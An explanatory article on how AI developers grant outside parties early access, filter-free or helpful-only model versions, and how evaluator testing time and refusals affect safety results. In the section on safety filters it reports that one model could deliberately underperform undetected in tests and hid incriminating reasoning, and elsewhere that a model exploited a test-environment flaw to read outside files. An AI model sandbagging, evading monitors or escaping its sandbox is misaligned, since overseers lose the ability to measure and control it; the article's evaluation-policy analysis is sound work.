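# Specialised access to frontier AI models: early access, versions without safety filters, and reporting who receives them

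## What specialised access is

Specialised access is access to an AI model that its developer gives to chosen outside parties on terms unavailable to the public. For example, a university laboratory may test a model weeks before its launch, or a government institute may use a copy that answers questions the public version refuses. The people and organisations given this access, called *recipients*, include academics, independent researchers, companies and governments. What they get ranges from some free use of an ordinary product to a view of the model's internal workings.

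Specialised access matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a recent example. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported in June that OpenAI would open the model only to customers approved by the Trump administration. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reported that about 20 approved partners had access at launch.

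### Models, interfaces and safeguards

A language model is a neural network. Its *weights* are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network produces useful text. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model, alter it and pass it on, so the developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers. They sell only access to the model, either in a chat product or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model over the internet and receive answers. A model offered this way is called *closed*, and one whose weights the developer publishes for download is called *open-weight*.

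Customers interact with more than the model. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish the model from the system around it, which includes the user interface, data connections and safety filters. The same model weights can run inside many systems with quite different risks.

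Some safeguards are built into the model, and others are separate parts of the system. *Refusal training* changes the model's weights so that the model itself declines harmful requests. A *safety filter* is a separate component, often a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. The developer can switch a filter off for one user without changing the model, which gives that user a *filter-free variant*. This variant may still refuse some requests, because the refusal training is still in the weights. Avoiding those refusals requires a different version of the model, called a *helpful-only model*, which never had refusal training or has had it removed, and which complies with nearly all requests. People often call both of these "unfiltered", although they differ greatly in what they will do.

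Developers also save versions of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. An early checkpoint may differ from the released model in its abilities as well as its behaviour.

The remaining basic terms describe how far a user can see inside. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the possibilities into three levels:

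| Level | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning the model writes out before it answers |
| Grey-box | See some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or train the model further on the user's own data (*fine-tuning*) |
| White-box | See and change the model's internal states while it runs, and control how further training alters it |

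White-box access, which lets researchers study the inside of a model, does not require handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer white-box tools through an API, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

### Four ways to differ from a paying customer

Specialised access differs in at least one of four ways from what an ordinary paying customer gets. Anyone who accepts the terms and pays the list price gets the released model with its safeguards on, through whatever interface the developer sells, up to a standard limit on the number of requests.

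The most familiar form of specialised access is *early access*, which is use of a model, or an unfinished version of it, before its public release. What a tester can find out depends on both how early the access begins and how long it lasts. Continued use of a model after the public has lost it is also specialised access. A researcher may need this to repeat an experiment on a model that the developer has since replaced. A *trusted-access programme* gives vetted users a model, or model abilities, that the developer withholds from everyone else. O'Brien reported that Anthropic brought back its cybersecurity model Mythos 5 in June 2026 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

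A recipient may also get weaker safeguards: a filter-free variant, a helpful-only model, or a version with the protections relaxed for one subject only.

Depth of inspection means the levels in the table above, but the level alone does not determine whether access is specialised. Fine-tuning counts as grey-box access, but some developers sell it to any customer, as Microsoft's Azure cloud service did for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A customer who buys it this way does not have specialised access. Whether access is specialised depends on what is on sale for that model at the time, so a permission can stop being specialised when it goes on general sale.

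Finally, specialised access can involve price and priority. A recipient may pay less or nothing, or may send far more requests than the normal limit allows. This can be decisive for research. Charnock and colleagues note that the rate limits on a commercial model may keep evaluators from running enough tests for a statistically significant result.

The depth of access to a model is independent of which safeguards are in place. The classification by Charnock and colleagues counts training checkpoints, helpful-only models and the power to switch off classifiers as black-box access, because an evaluator who uses them still only sends and reads text. Conversely, an evaluator could study the internals of the public model with every safeguard in place. The classification also has a category for information, such as summaries of the training data or the developer's own test results. Evaluators often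 need these documents to make sense of what they observe, but someone who receives only documents does not have specialised access, because that requires access to the model itself.

One recipient may have several of these advantages together. Suppose a government institute tests a helpful-only checkpoint a month before launch and pays nothing for it. Its access differs from a paying customer's in time, safeguards and price, but is still black-box. A real but more modest example is OpenAI's 2025 release of o3. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, METR received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. It is an *external evaluator*, an organisation outside the developer that tests models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards.

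### Cases at the edge

An enterprise beta tester is a company that tries a product before general sale. The company has early access if the developer picks the testers and the model is not yet available to others, even if the company's motive is commercial. If anyone can sign up, the access is ordinary. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to the most advanced models before the public gets them. A company that tests a new feature built on a model already on sale has early access to the feature but ordinary access to the model.

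Free credits are harder to classify. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers up to $1,000 of API use on its public models, valid for 12 months. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) explains that such schemes exist because serious outside testing can be expensive, which shuts some researchers out. The developer chooses who gets the credits and the public cannot have them, so they meet the definition of specialised access, but only on price. The researcher otherwise gets the same access as a paying customer, which is a good reason to record credits separately from other specialised access. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores what AI developers disclose, gives credits their own item, although its notes on specialised access also mention subsidised access.

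A cloud company that hosts a closed model's weights does not seem to be a recipient of specialised access if its contract allows it only to run the model for other people's requests. Read literally, the definition would make it the most privileged recipient of all, because it holds more of the model than most evaluators ever will. But it cannot use or study the model for its own purposes. Protecting the weights it holds is still necessary, as a matter of security. The host becomes a recipient once its own engineers may try the model before launch or examine its internals. Its customers do not have specialised access, since they use the released model through its service on the usual terms.

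A contractor who works under the developer's direction and inside its systems counts as staff for this purpose. A separate organisation that the developer pays to test a model is still an outside party, and it is a recipient if it gets an unreleased version. The fee may well affect how far its verdict should be trusted, but it doesn't change what the organisation was able to see. Hurel and colleagues make the same distinction when they define third-party evaluation as evaluation by an organisation distinct from the developer.

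Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has little specialised access left to grant, because anyone can download the model, inspect it fully and retrain it to drop its refusals. The developer also gives up control. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists the inability to monitor downloaded models and the reduced power to revoke access among the reasons developers give for keeping models closed. After publication, a developer may still reserve intermediate checkpoints for selected researchers, or lend out computing power to run a model that is free to download but expensive to operate. It may also give the weights to a selected few before publishing them, which is how the modern history of specialised access begins.

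### From GPT-2 to model access governance

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but declined to publish it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI withheld the model because people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI instead released a much smaller version, about 8% of the full size by MIT Technology Review's count.

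In May OpenAI added two mechanisms. *Staged release* meant publishing successively larger versions, with a pause after each to see how people used it. *Partnership-based sharing* meant giving unreleased versions to selected partners in the AI and security communities. By August OpenAI had named four research organisations that were studying the unreleased full-size model: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. It also published a template legal agreement that other developers could use to share their models in the same way. This was specialised access in nearly the present sense, with chosen recipients and a fixed research purpose.

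The partners' work informed the decision to publish. Cornell's researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI said this small gap made it more inclined to release the full model, which it did in November. The Middlebury team's work gave a reason against release, because the team had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by the November release, but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. By August it had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the model did little more than allow time for study.

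Partners and the public both received GPT-2 as a file, which could not be recalled once sent. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed a way to avoid this problem. It described a model as both information, which people can copy and modify, and a tool, which people can use without having the information. A developer that shares only the tool, through an API, can still monitor how people use it, change the rules, and cut off someone's access. The paper compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

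Shevlane's *structured access* combines two types of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are part of the software, while others are procedures, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by altering or copying the model. Shevlane classed GPT-2 as "selective disclosure" rather than structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and nothing stopped users from modifying them. His example of structured access was GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, which approved users could reach only through a web interface and an API.

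The argument for providing the tool rather than the file is that information about a model does not divide neatly into safe and dangerous parts. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could either produce no text or find substitute code online and use the model without restriction.

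Structured access is a broader idea than specialised access. Every GPT-3 customer, for example, had structured access. Access is specialised when the developer sets different controls for different people. Shevlane suggested tiered access for different types of user, and deeper access for trustworthy researchers who agree not to share anything that would help to reproduce the model. He also described an arrangement in which researchers without direct access to the model send the developer an analysis tool, and the developer runs it and returns the results.

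He also addressed the objection that this concentrates power in the developer. He answered that open publication lets each user do as they like with a model but gives them no say over what others do with it. To share that power, governments or independent bodies would have to set the rules of access. This is persuasive as a point about definitions, but it does little to answer the objection while developers set the rules themselves.

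Most frontier models ended up behind APIs. This kind of closed release can limit misuse, but Bucknall and Trager (2023) observed in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that it also makes it hard to give outsiders enough access for important safety research.

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, December 2024) describes any access arrangement by three components. *Model aspects* are the parts or products of a model that a developer might share, such as weights, code, training data or outputs. *Access styles* are what people may do with these aspects, such as sampling answers, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying. *Access groups* are the people who might receive access, from the developer's staff through governments and trusted auditors to the general public. Governing access then means deciding which groups get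 which styles of access to which aspects, and under what circumstances.

The scheme makes the earlier puzzle of the cloud host easier to describe, because the host holds the weights (an aspect) but may only serve them (a style). Kembery and colleagues proposed it to replace "open versus closed", which they thought gave decision-makers the wrong intuitions. They also had doubts about the popular alternative, a single spectrum of openness, because it suggests that what people can do with a model rises steadily as the developer shares more of it. The styles are not completely separate, since a user may be able to work out something about one component through another. For instance, word probabilities returned through an API can reveal details of a model's size and architecture.

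The position paper warned against both too much access and too little. If a developer publishes a model's weights by mistake, they spread worldwide and cannot be recalled. Restrictions that are too tight can delay safety research while models are still safe enough to study freely. The paper acknowledged that hardly anyone had measured either effect, and that existing research had concentrated on public access and neglected governments and outside evaluators. It has no data of its own, so it provides terms for discussing access but leaves open how much anyone should have.

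Work since then has paid more attention to who the recipients are. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators, and for cybersecurity researchers and companies who use models for defence, because AI laboratories have treated these groups differently. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (October 2026) proposes tiers of access. It would allow anonymous use of deliberately limited educational models, give registered users stronger ones, and open frontier models only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes, with full logging. It calls the top tier "structured access", a term that Shevlane used in 2022 to cover everyone with a GPT-3 account.

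## Early access: using a model before its release

Four research organisations had early access to the full-size GPT-2 and studied it before its public release in 2019. Developers now usually provide early access through an API, and do so for three purposes.

Early access has three purposes. The first is safety testing, in which an external evaluator tests whether the model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out weeks of AI research unaided. The second is outside research, in which recipients study their own questions and need not give a verdict on the model. The third is commercial. Customers try the model on their own work, report faults and get their products ready for launch.

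The same early copy of a model can serve safety testing, academic research and product development. Suppose a developer offers one checkpoint through an API a month before launch. An evaluator tests it for dangerous capabilities, a university group collects data for a paper, and a software company checks that its coding assistant still works. All three query the same weights, and only their terms of use differ. The purposes also overlap in practice. Security testers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, spent several weeks on GPT-5 before its release. The number of outside organisations with early access is therefore a poor measure of how much safety testing took place.

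When access should start also depends on its purpose, because customers want a nearly finished model, while evaluators need to start well before the developer decides whether to release it.

### From invitation to publication

Early access starts with an invitation, which is mostly at the developer's discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the developers' safety policies, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". An evaluator invited once may not be invited again. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested its predecessor.

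The evaluator then signs a contract. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) make the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement confidential. Evaluators need OpenAI's written approval to publish research, and OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers all its evaluators payment in money or API credits regardless of their findings, though some decline it. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic under an unpaid agreement.

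Next the developer supplies a checkpoint and some information about it. For GPT-5, OpenAI shared selected results from its own tests and let several organisations read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided API access with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff (METR, 2026).

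METR tested Mythos 5.1 on three sets of tasks: open-ended research with a written report, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and problems in conceptual reasoning. The model generally beat public models and did especially well in the training contest, but it fell below expert level on the research and reasoning tasks, which need the most judgement. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tests only supplemented METR's main evidence, much of which came from Anthropic, so this conclusion was less independent than one based on METR's own testing.

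The evaluator reports to the developer before the public sees anything. For Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The developer then decides whether to release the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and risks, outside testers' input contributes to the company's risk determinations and its "launch decision-making". The summary is usually published at launch, and METR's appeared in the system card and on its website when Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September 2026.

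### How long evaluators have had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled the public record up to April 2026, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The list covers only models for which a source gives some indication of time, so it may not represent the industry. The table below combines it with METR's and Anthropic's documents on later models. It separates durations that a source states from those that follow only from dates. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Apollo Research specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio tests for biological risks.

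| Model and release | Testers | Stated duration | Inferred from dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | None | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | None | About 2.5 months before launch |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | None | 12 days |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | None | 6 days |
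| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 4 weeks from first checkpoint to launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | 7 days from first access to launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 days from first checkpoint to preliminary findings |
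| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | None | Less than the 12 days from first checkpoint to launch |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | None | 8 days |
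| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | None | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | None | Findings dated 47 days before launch |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. No access period with a definite stated length was that long. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR's four weeks would be 20 business days, but the public record does not show whether METR kept its access until launch.

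Testers who get a model seven days before launch have less than seven days to test it. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025 and Anthropic released it the following Monday, which left five working days. In that time the testers had to set up their tests, run them, check odd results and report back early enough for Anthropic to use the findings. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of trying to break the model's safeguards. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before launch.

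The time evaluators have determines what testing they can do. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, using existing tests and simple prompts. They rarely have time to design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat runs that failed. Apollo Research judged that it would need significant time to develop the right experiments for Opus 4.6, and declined to give a formal assessment.

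Longer early access would not solve every problem. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities because it did not have enough difficult tasks ready. In the excerpt printed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

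### The checkpoint problem

Developers often continue training and adjusting a model while outsiders test it, so the results may not hold for the released version. A reassuring result can become outdated if the model's abilities improve after the test, and a published warning can describe a fault that the developer fixed before release.

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's own results in the Mythos 5.1 system card come from the final version unless the card notes otherwise, but Anthropic gives outside testers "different iterations" of the model. Internal and external results in the same document may therefore describe different versions. The interval between testing and release can also be long. The findings on Mythos 5.2 in METR (2026) date from 23 September and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere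 calls "Model 3 Early". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release on 9 November.

Starting early gives evaluators time for careful work, but the version they test may differ a good deal from the final one. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before release. Waiting for the final version leaves only a few days for testing.

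Developers can reduce the problem by supplying newer checkpoints as they produce them. Apollo Research received a second checkpoint of Opus 4.6 two days after the first. But evaluators have to repeat tests on the new version, which takes time they may not have. A developer can also tell the evaluator whether its findings fit the developer's own results, as OpenAI did for METR in 2025. This takes little effort, but the evaluator has to trust the developer's account.

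annawang (2026) proposes a stricter solution in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer would file each checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the developer could not test one version and use another. The proposal mainly concerns use inside the company, but annawang notes that the waiting period could apply to public release instead. Its main drawback is that even a small correction to a model starts a new wait. annawang would let the auditor authorise early use of a named checkpoint in an emergency.

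### OpenAI's programme for safety researchers

In *Early access for safety testing* (December 2024), OpenAI invited safety researchers outside its formal testing process to apply for early access to its next frontier models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*, applicants described their research focus and experience, linked to their earlier papers and code, and chose which of the two models to test.

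OpenAI suggested that researchers build new evaluations or make controlled demonstrations of how the models' abilities might cause serious harm. One of its examples was AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how harmful AI agents are. OpenAI said the programme did not replace its formal safety testing.

OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited use to safety research and barred recipients from sharing their access, training other models on the outputs or trying to extract OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could read prompts and answers to enforce the terms, and could withdraw access without notice. Researchers did not have to report back, but OpenAI could use any feedback they gave however it chose.

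Researchers had no duty to report what they found, so this was early access for research rather than for testing. A researcher who found something alarming could tell OpenAI before launch or save it for a paper months later. This freedom suited researchers with their own questions, but OpenAI could not count on hearing the results before it decided on a release. OpenAI could also withdraw access without notice, which was a risk for anyone planning a long experiment.

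The programme does not appear to have continued. Its page still gives 10 January 2025 as the closing date for applications. OpenAI has since started a different scheme for outsiders, the Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reported that fellows receive stipends, technical support and access to OpenAI models, but did not mention unreleased models.

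### Does early testing affect release decisions?

Developers justify early testing partly on the ground that it informs their decisions about release. The argument needs four premises:

1. Outside testers learn something that the developer does not already know.
2. They report it before the developer makes its decision.
3. The finding still applies to the version that the developer releases.
4. The developer is willing to change its plans in response.

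Some evidence suggests that testers learn new things. When OpenAI was preparing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it estimated what a malicious user might achieve by retraining them to be as dangerous as it could make them. Outside reviewers recommended improvements to this method, and OpenAI adopted some of them. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, which Anthropic rated a low-severity incident. More often, outsiders seem to confirm what the developer already believes. METR's findings on Mythos 5 and 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's, and in both cases Anthropic gave most weight to its own staff's experience of using the model. Independent agreement is still useful evidence, but less so when the evaluator relied largely on information from the developer.

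The six days between METR's preliminary results and the launch of GPT-5 probably gave OpenAI enough time to postpone the release or tighten a filter, but not to retrain the model. Whether a finding still applies at launch depends on how much the model has changed since the tested checkpoint, which the developer knows more about than the evaluator.

The evidence is weakest on whether developers act on what evaluators find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, Belfer Center, 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. The study counted only responses that a company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding, so it would miss a problem that was fixed quietly. It also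 covers third-party evaluations in general, not only those done before release. Still, it shows that outsiders usually cannot verify that a finding made a difference.

Sceptics can object that much early testing is mainly publicity. If an evaluator has only a week and the launch date is already fixed, its findings are unlikely to change the decision to release the model. The developer can still name a respected evaluator in the system card, and readers may take this as an endorsement.

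Defenders can reply that even a short test may catch a large and unexpected jump in ability, and that a release decision covers safeguards as well as the launch date. Ticong reported that findings from earlier government testing had informed changes to Anthropic's defences. Evaluators can also use what they learn about one model when testing the next. Anthropic published both Apollo Research's refusal to assess Opus 4.6 and METR's request for more time with Mythos 5, unflattering remarks that a developer interested only in publicity would have little reason to print.

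This reply rebuts the claim that early testing is only publicity, but it does not show that outside findings change launches. Clear evidence would be a dated case where a developer delayed or restricted a release because of an outside result. OpenAI says external assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but the examples it describes in detail are of better methods and additional evidence.

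Evaluating models throughout development is one way to avoid a rushed test before launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a fixed month, whether or not a release was near. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for this approach: some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before its release, so a test of the final checkpoint would come too late to catch them.

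Developers have begun to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI agreed to a four-month pilot with six people from Apollo Research, who will study models during training, evaluation and internal use. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The pilot was one of four such agreements OpenAI signed that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

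More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for full editorial control for evaluators and openness about the access they receive. The arrangement for Mythos 5.1 fits poorly with the demand for editorial control because Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. Developers can also disregard the results even when evaluators get longer and deeper access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

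## Access without safety filters

Even with a month of early access, an evaluator may learn little about a model's dangerous abilities if its safeguards block the requests that would reveal them. Developers therefore give some evaluators versions with weaker safeguards. These versions differ in which safeguards they keep.

### Which safeguards are missing

| Arrangement | Missing | Still in place |
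|---|---|---|
| Filters switched off | The classifiers that screen requests and answers, for every subject or only one | Refusal training, so the model itself may still decline |
| Helpful-only model | Refusal training, and usually the filters too | Nothing inside the model, though the developer can keep filters running around it |
| Base model | All training after the first stage, including refusal training | As for a helpful-only model |
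| Unfiltered fine-tuning | Checks on what the user trains the model to do | Refusal training at the start, which the user's own training may weaken, and any filters the developer leaves on |

A base model has completed only the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It has not learned to refuse requests or to answer questions, and it may respond to a question with more questions. A helpful-only model answers directly. OpenAI makes its helpful-only models through further training after the first stage. A base model may score low only because it is awkward to use, so a helpful-only model is usually a better guide to what a person could get from a model.

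Refusal training is also a matter of degree. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company can make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Developers can also loosen the limits for chosen users, as they do for vetted cyber defenders.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is the public version, and Mythos relaxes some of the safeguards on biology and cybersecurity for vetted users. Mythos lacks some of the filters but keeps its refusal training. Anthropic at one point describes it as having "no safeguards", but the same document reports that it refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. For its most sensitive biological tests, Anthropic used a third, helpful-only version. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before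 each conversation, also works as a safeguard. On Anthropic's website, the safety instructions in the prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so an evaluator who uses the API without them is testing a slightly less protected product.

Account monitoring is separate from all of these. In each arrangement the model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can record what the user sends, look for misuse and cut off access. But developers often agree not to keep records of evaluators' use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, asked about this in a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies. Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered that they neither log nor retain evaluators' interactions before release. OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible.

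The survey gives protecting evaluators' intellectual property as the reason for not logging. A developer that kept the test questions could also tune its next model to them. But without logging, neither filters nor monitoring restrain an evaluator using a helpful-only model. Preventing misuse then depends on vetting, contracts and security rules, which makes the choice of evaluator more important.

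### What a refusal hides

One reason to give evaluators versions without safety filters is that a refusal doesn't show whether a model is unable to do a dangerous task or is only being held back by its safeguards. The difference matters because safeguards can fail, and someone who steals the weights does not have to use the developer's filters. Testing a model only with its safeguards on can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless.

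OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show how much refusals can affect a model's test score. One test has 60 four-option multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge and troubleshooting needed to create a biological threat. OpenAI treats 80%, the score of a consensus of experts, as its warning level. Astra scored 63.33%, but its score rose to 90.00% when OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success.

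In whole questions, 63.33% is 38 correct answers and 90.00% is 54. Astra therefore withheld a full answer to 16 questions and got 6 wrong. Its true ability depends on how it would have done on those 16:

| Assumption about the 16 questions | Correct out of 60 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 38 | 63% |
| Random guesses | 42 | 70% |
| As accurate as on the 44 it answered | About 52 | 86% |
| All correct | 54 | 90% |

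Astra answered 44 questions and got 38 right. It needed 48 correct answers to reach the warning level, so it would have had to get at least 10 right among the 16 questions it refused. Its accuracy on the others suggests that it could have, but the refused questions may have been harder, in which case the third row is too high. OpenAI used the last row as a cautious upper bound. A helpful-only model would attempt nearly all the questions, so testers could measure its performance on them instead of assuming it.

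Refusals do not always affect whether a model exceeds the warning level. On three other tests of laboratory knowledge at the same risk level, Astra exceeded the warning level on two and fell short on the third, whether or not OpenAI adjusted for refusals. OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version on three new and harder prediction tasks, about a human protein, coronaviruses and the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. The helpful-only version did slightly better than the released model on two and slightly worse on one, and both versions stayed below the warning level on all three. The released model may have had little reason to refuse these tasks, since they involve making predictions from laboratory data rather than helping with a weapon.

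Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some of the biological tests. If a developer strengthens refusal training from one model to the next, the raw score could fall even if the underlying ability stayed the same or grew.

A helpful-only model is still an imperfect measure of ability. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on dual-use or harmful biology tasks, although Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. It was also an earlier snapshot than the released model, so the checkpoint problem with early access applies here too. The extra training may also have side effects. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 made overconfident plans and errors of scale, and Anthropic thought these faults might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If a helpful-only version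 makes more mistakes, testing it could understate the danger of the released model.

A model may also underperform on purpose without openly refusing, and removing its refusals does not prevent this. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform undetected in adversarial tests, most of which instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI reported fewer violations of security and safety restrictions overall than with the previous model, so the tests show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. Reading the model's written reasoning can help evaluators detect deliberate underperformance, but Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. Charnock and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data gives a more reliable upper bound on ability, since training can bring out abilities that prompts miss.

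### The guarded model and the public

A developer could correctly object that tests of the helpful-only version reveal little about everyday misuse, because the public never uses that version and what an ordinary criminal can do depends on the product on sale. Helpful-only tests are not enough on their own, because they would give the same score to two products with identical weights even if one had excellent filters and the other had none.

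But the objection is sound only if the safeguards hold, and developers do not claim that they always will. Anthropic protects its recent models against biological misuse with real-time classifiers, a bug bounty, rapid responses to newly found workarounds, and security against theft of the weights. Even with these measures, it rates the remaining catastrophic risk as low but not negligible. In one of OpenAI's robustness tests, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of many attempts. The public will make far more attempts than any evaluator can, so a clean result from a short test is weak evidence that safeguards will hold in a product with millions of users.

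Developers also change safeguards deliberately. Anthropic lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, and it adjusted the model's filters to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. An evaluator who had tested only the earlier, stricter product would have had little idea what such a change might let users do.

A model with safeguards may score zero on a test of whether it gives dangerous help because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to share it. Only a test without safeguards can distinguish these cases. A broken filter or a stolen copy adds little danger if the model lacks the knowledge, but a great deal if it has it. If it does, a test with safeguards then shows how much they protect users and potential victims.

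Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that test results from only the version with safety mitigations, or only the version without them, can mislead policymakers, who have to decide on access as well as safety standards. They reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found that companies rarely tested both versions, used no standard methods, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. They recommend that the law require developers to disclose a model's abilities before and after mitigation to approved government bodies, with minimum standards for public disclosure. Officials could then see detailed results without developers publishing a guide to what the model can do without safeguards.

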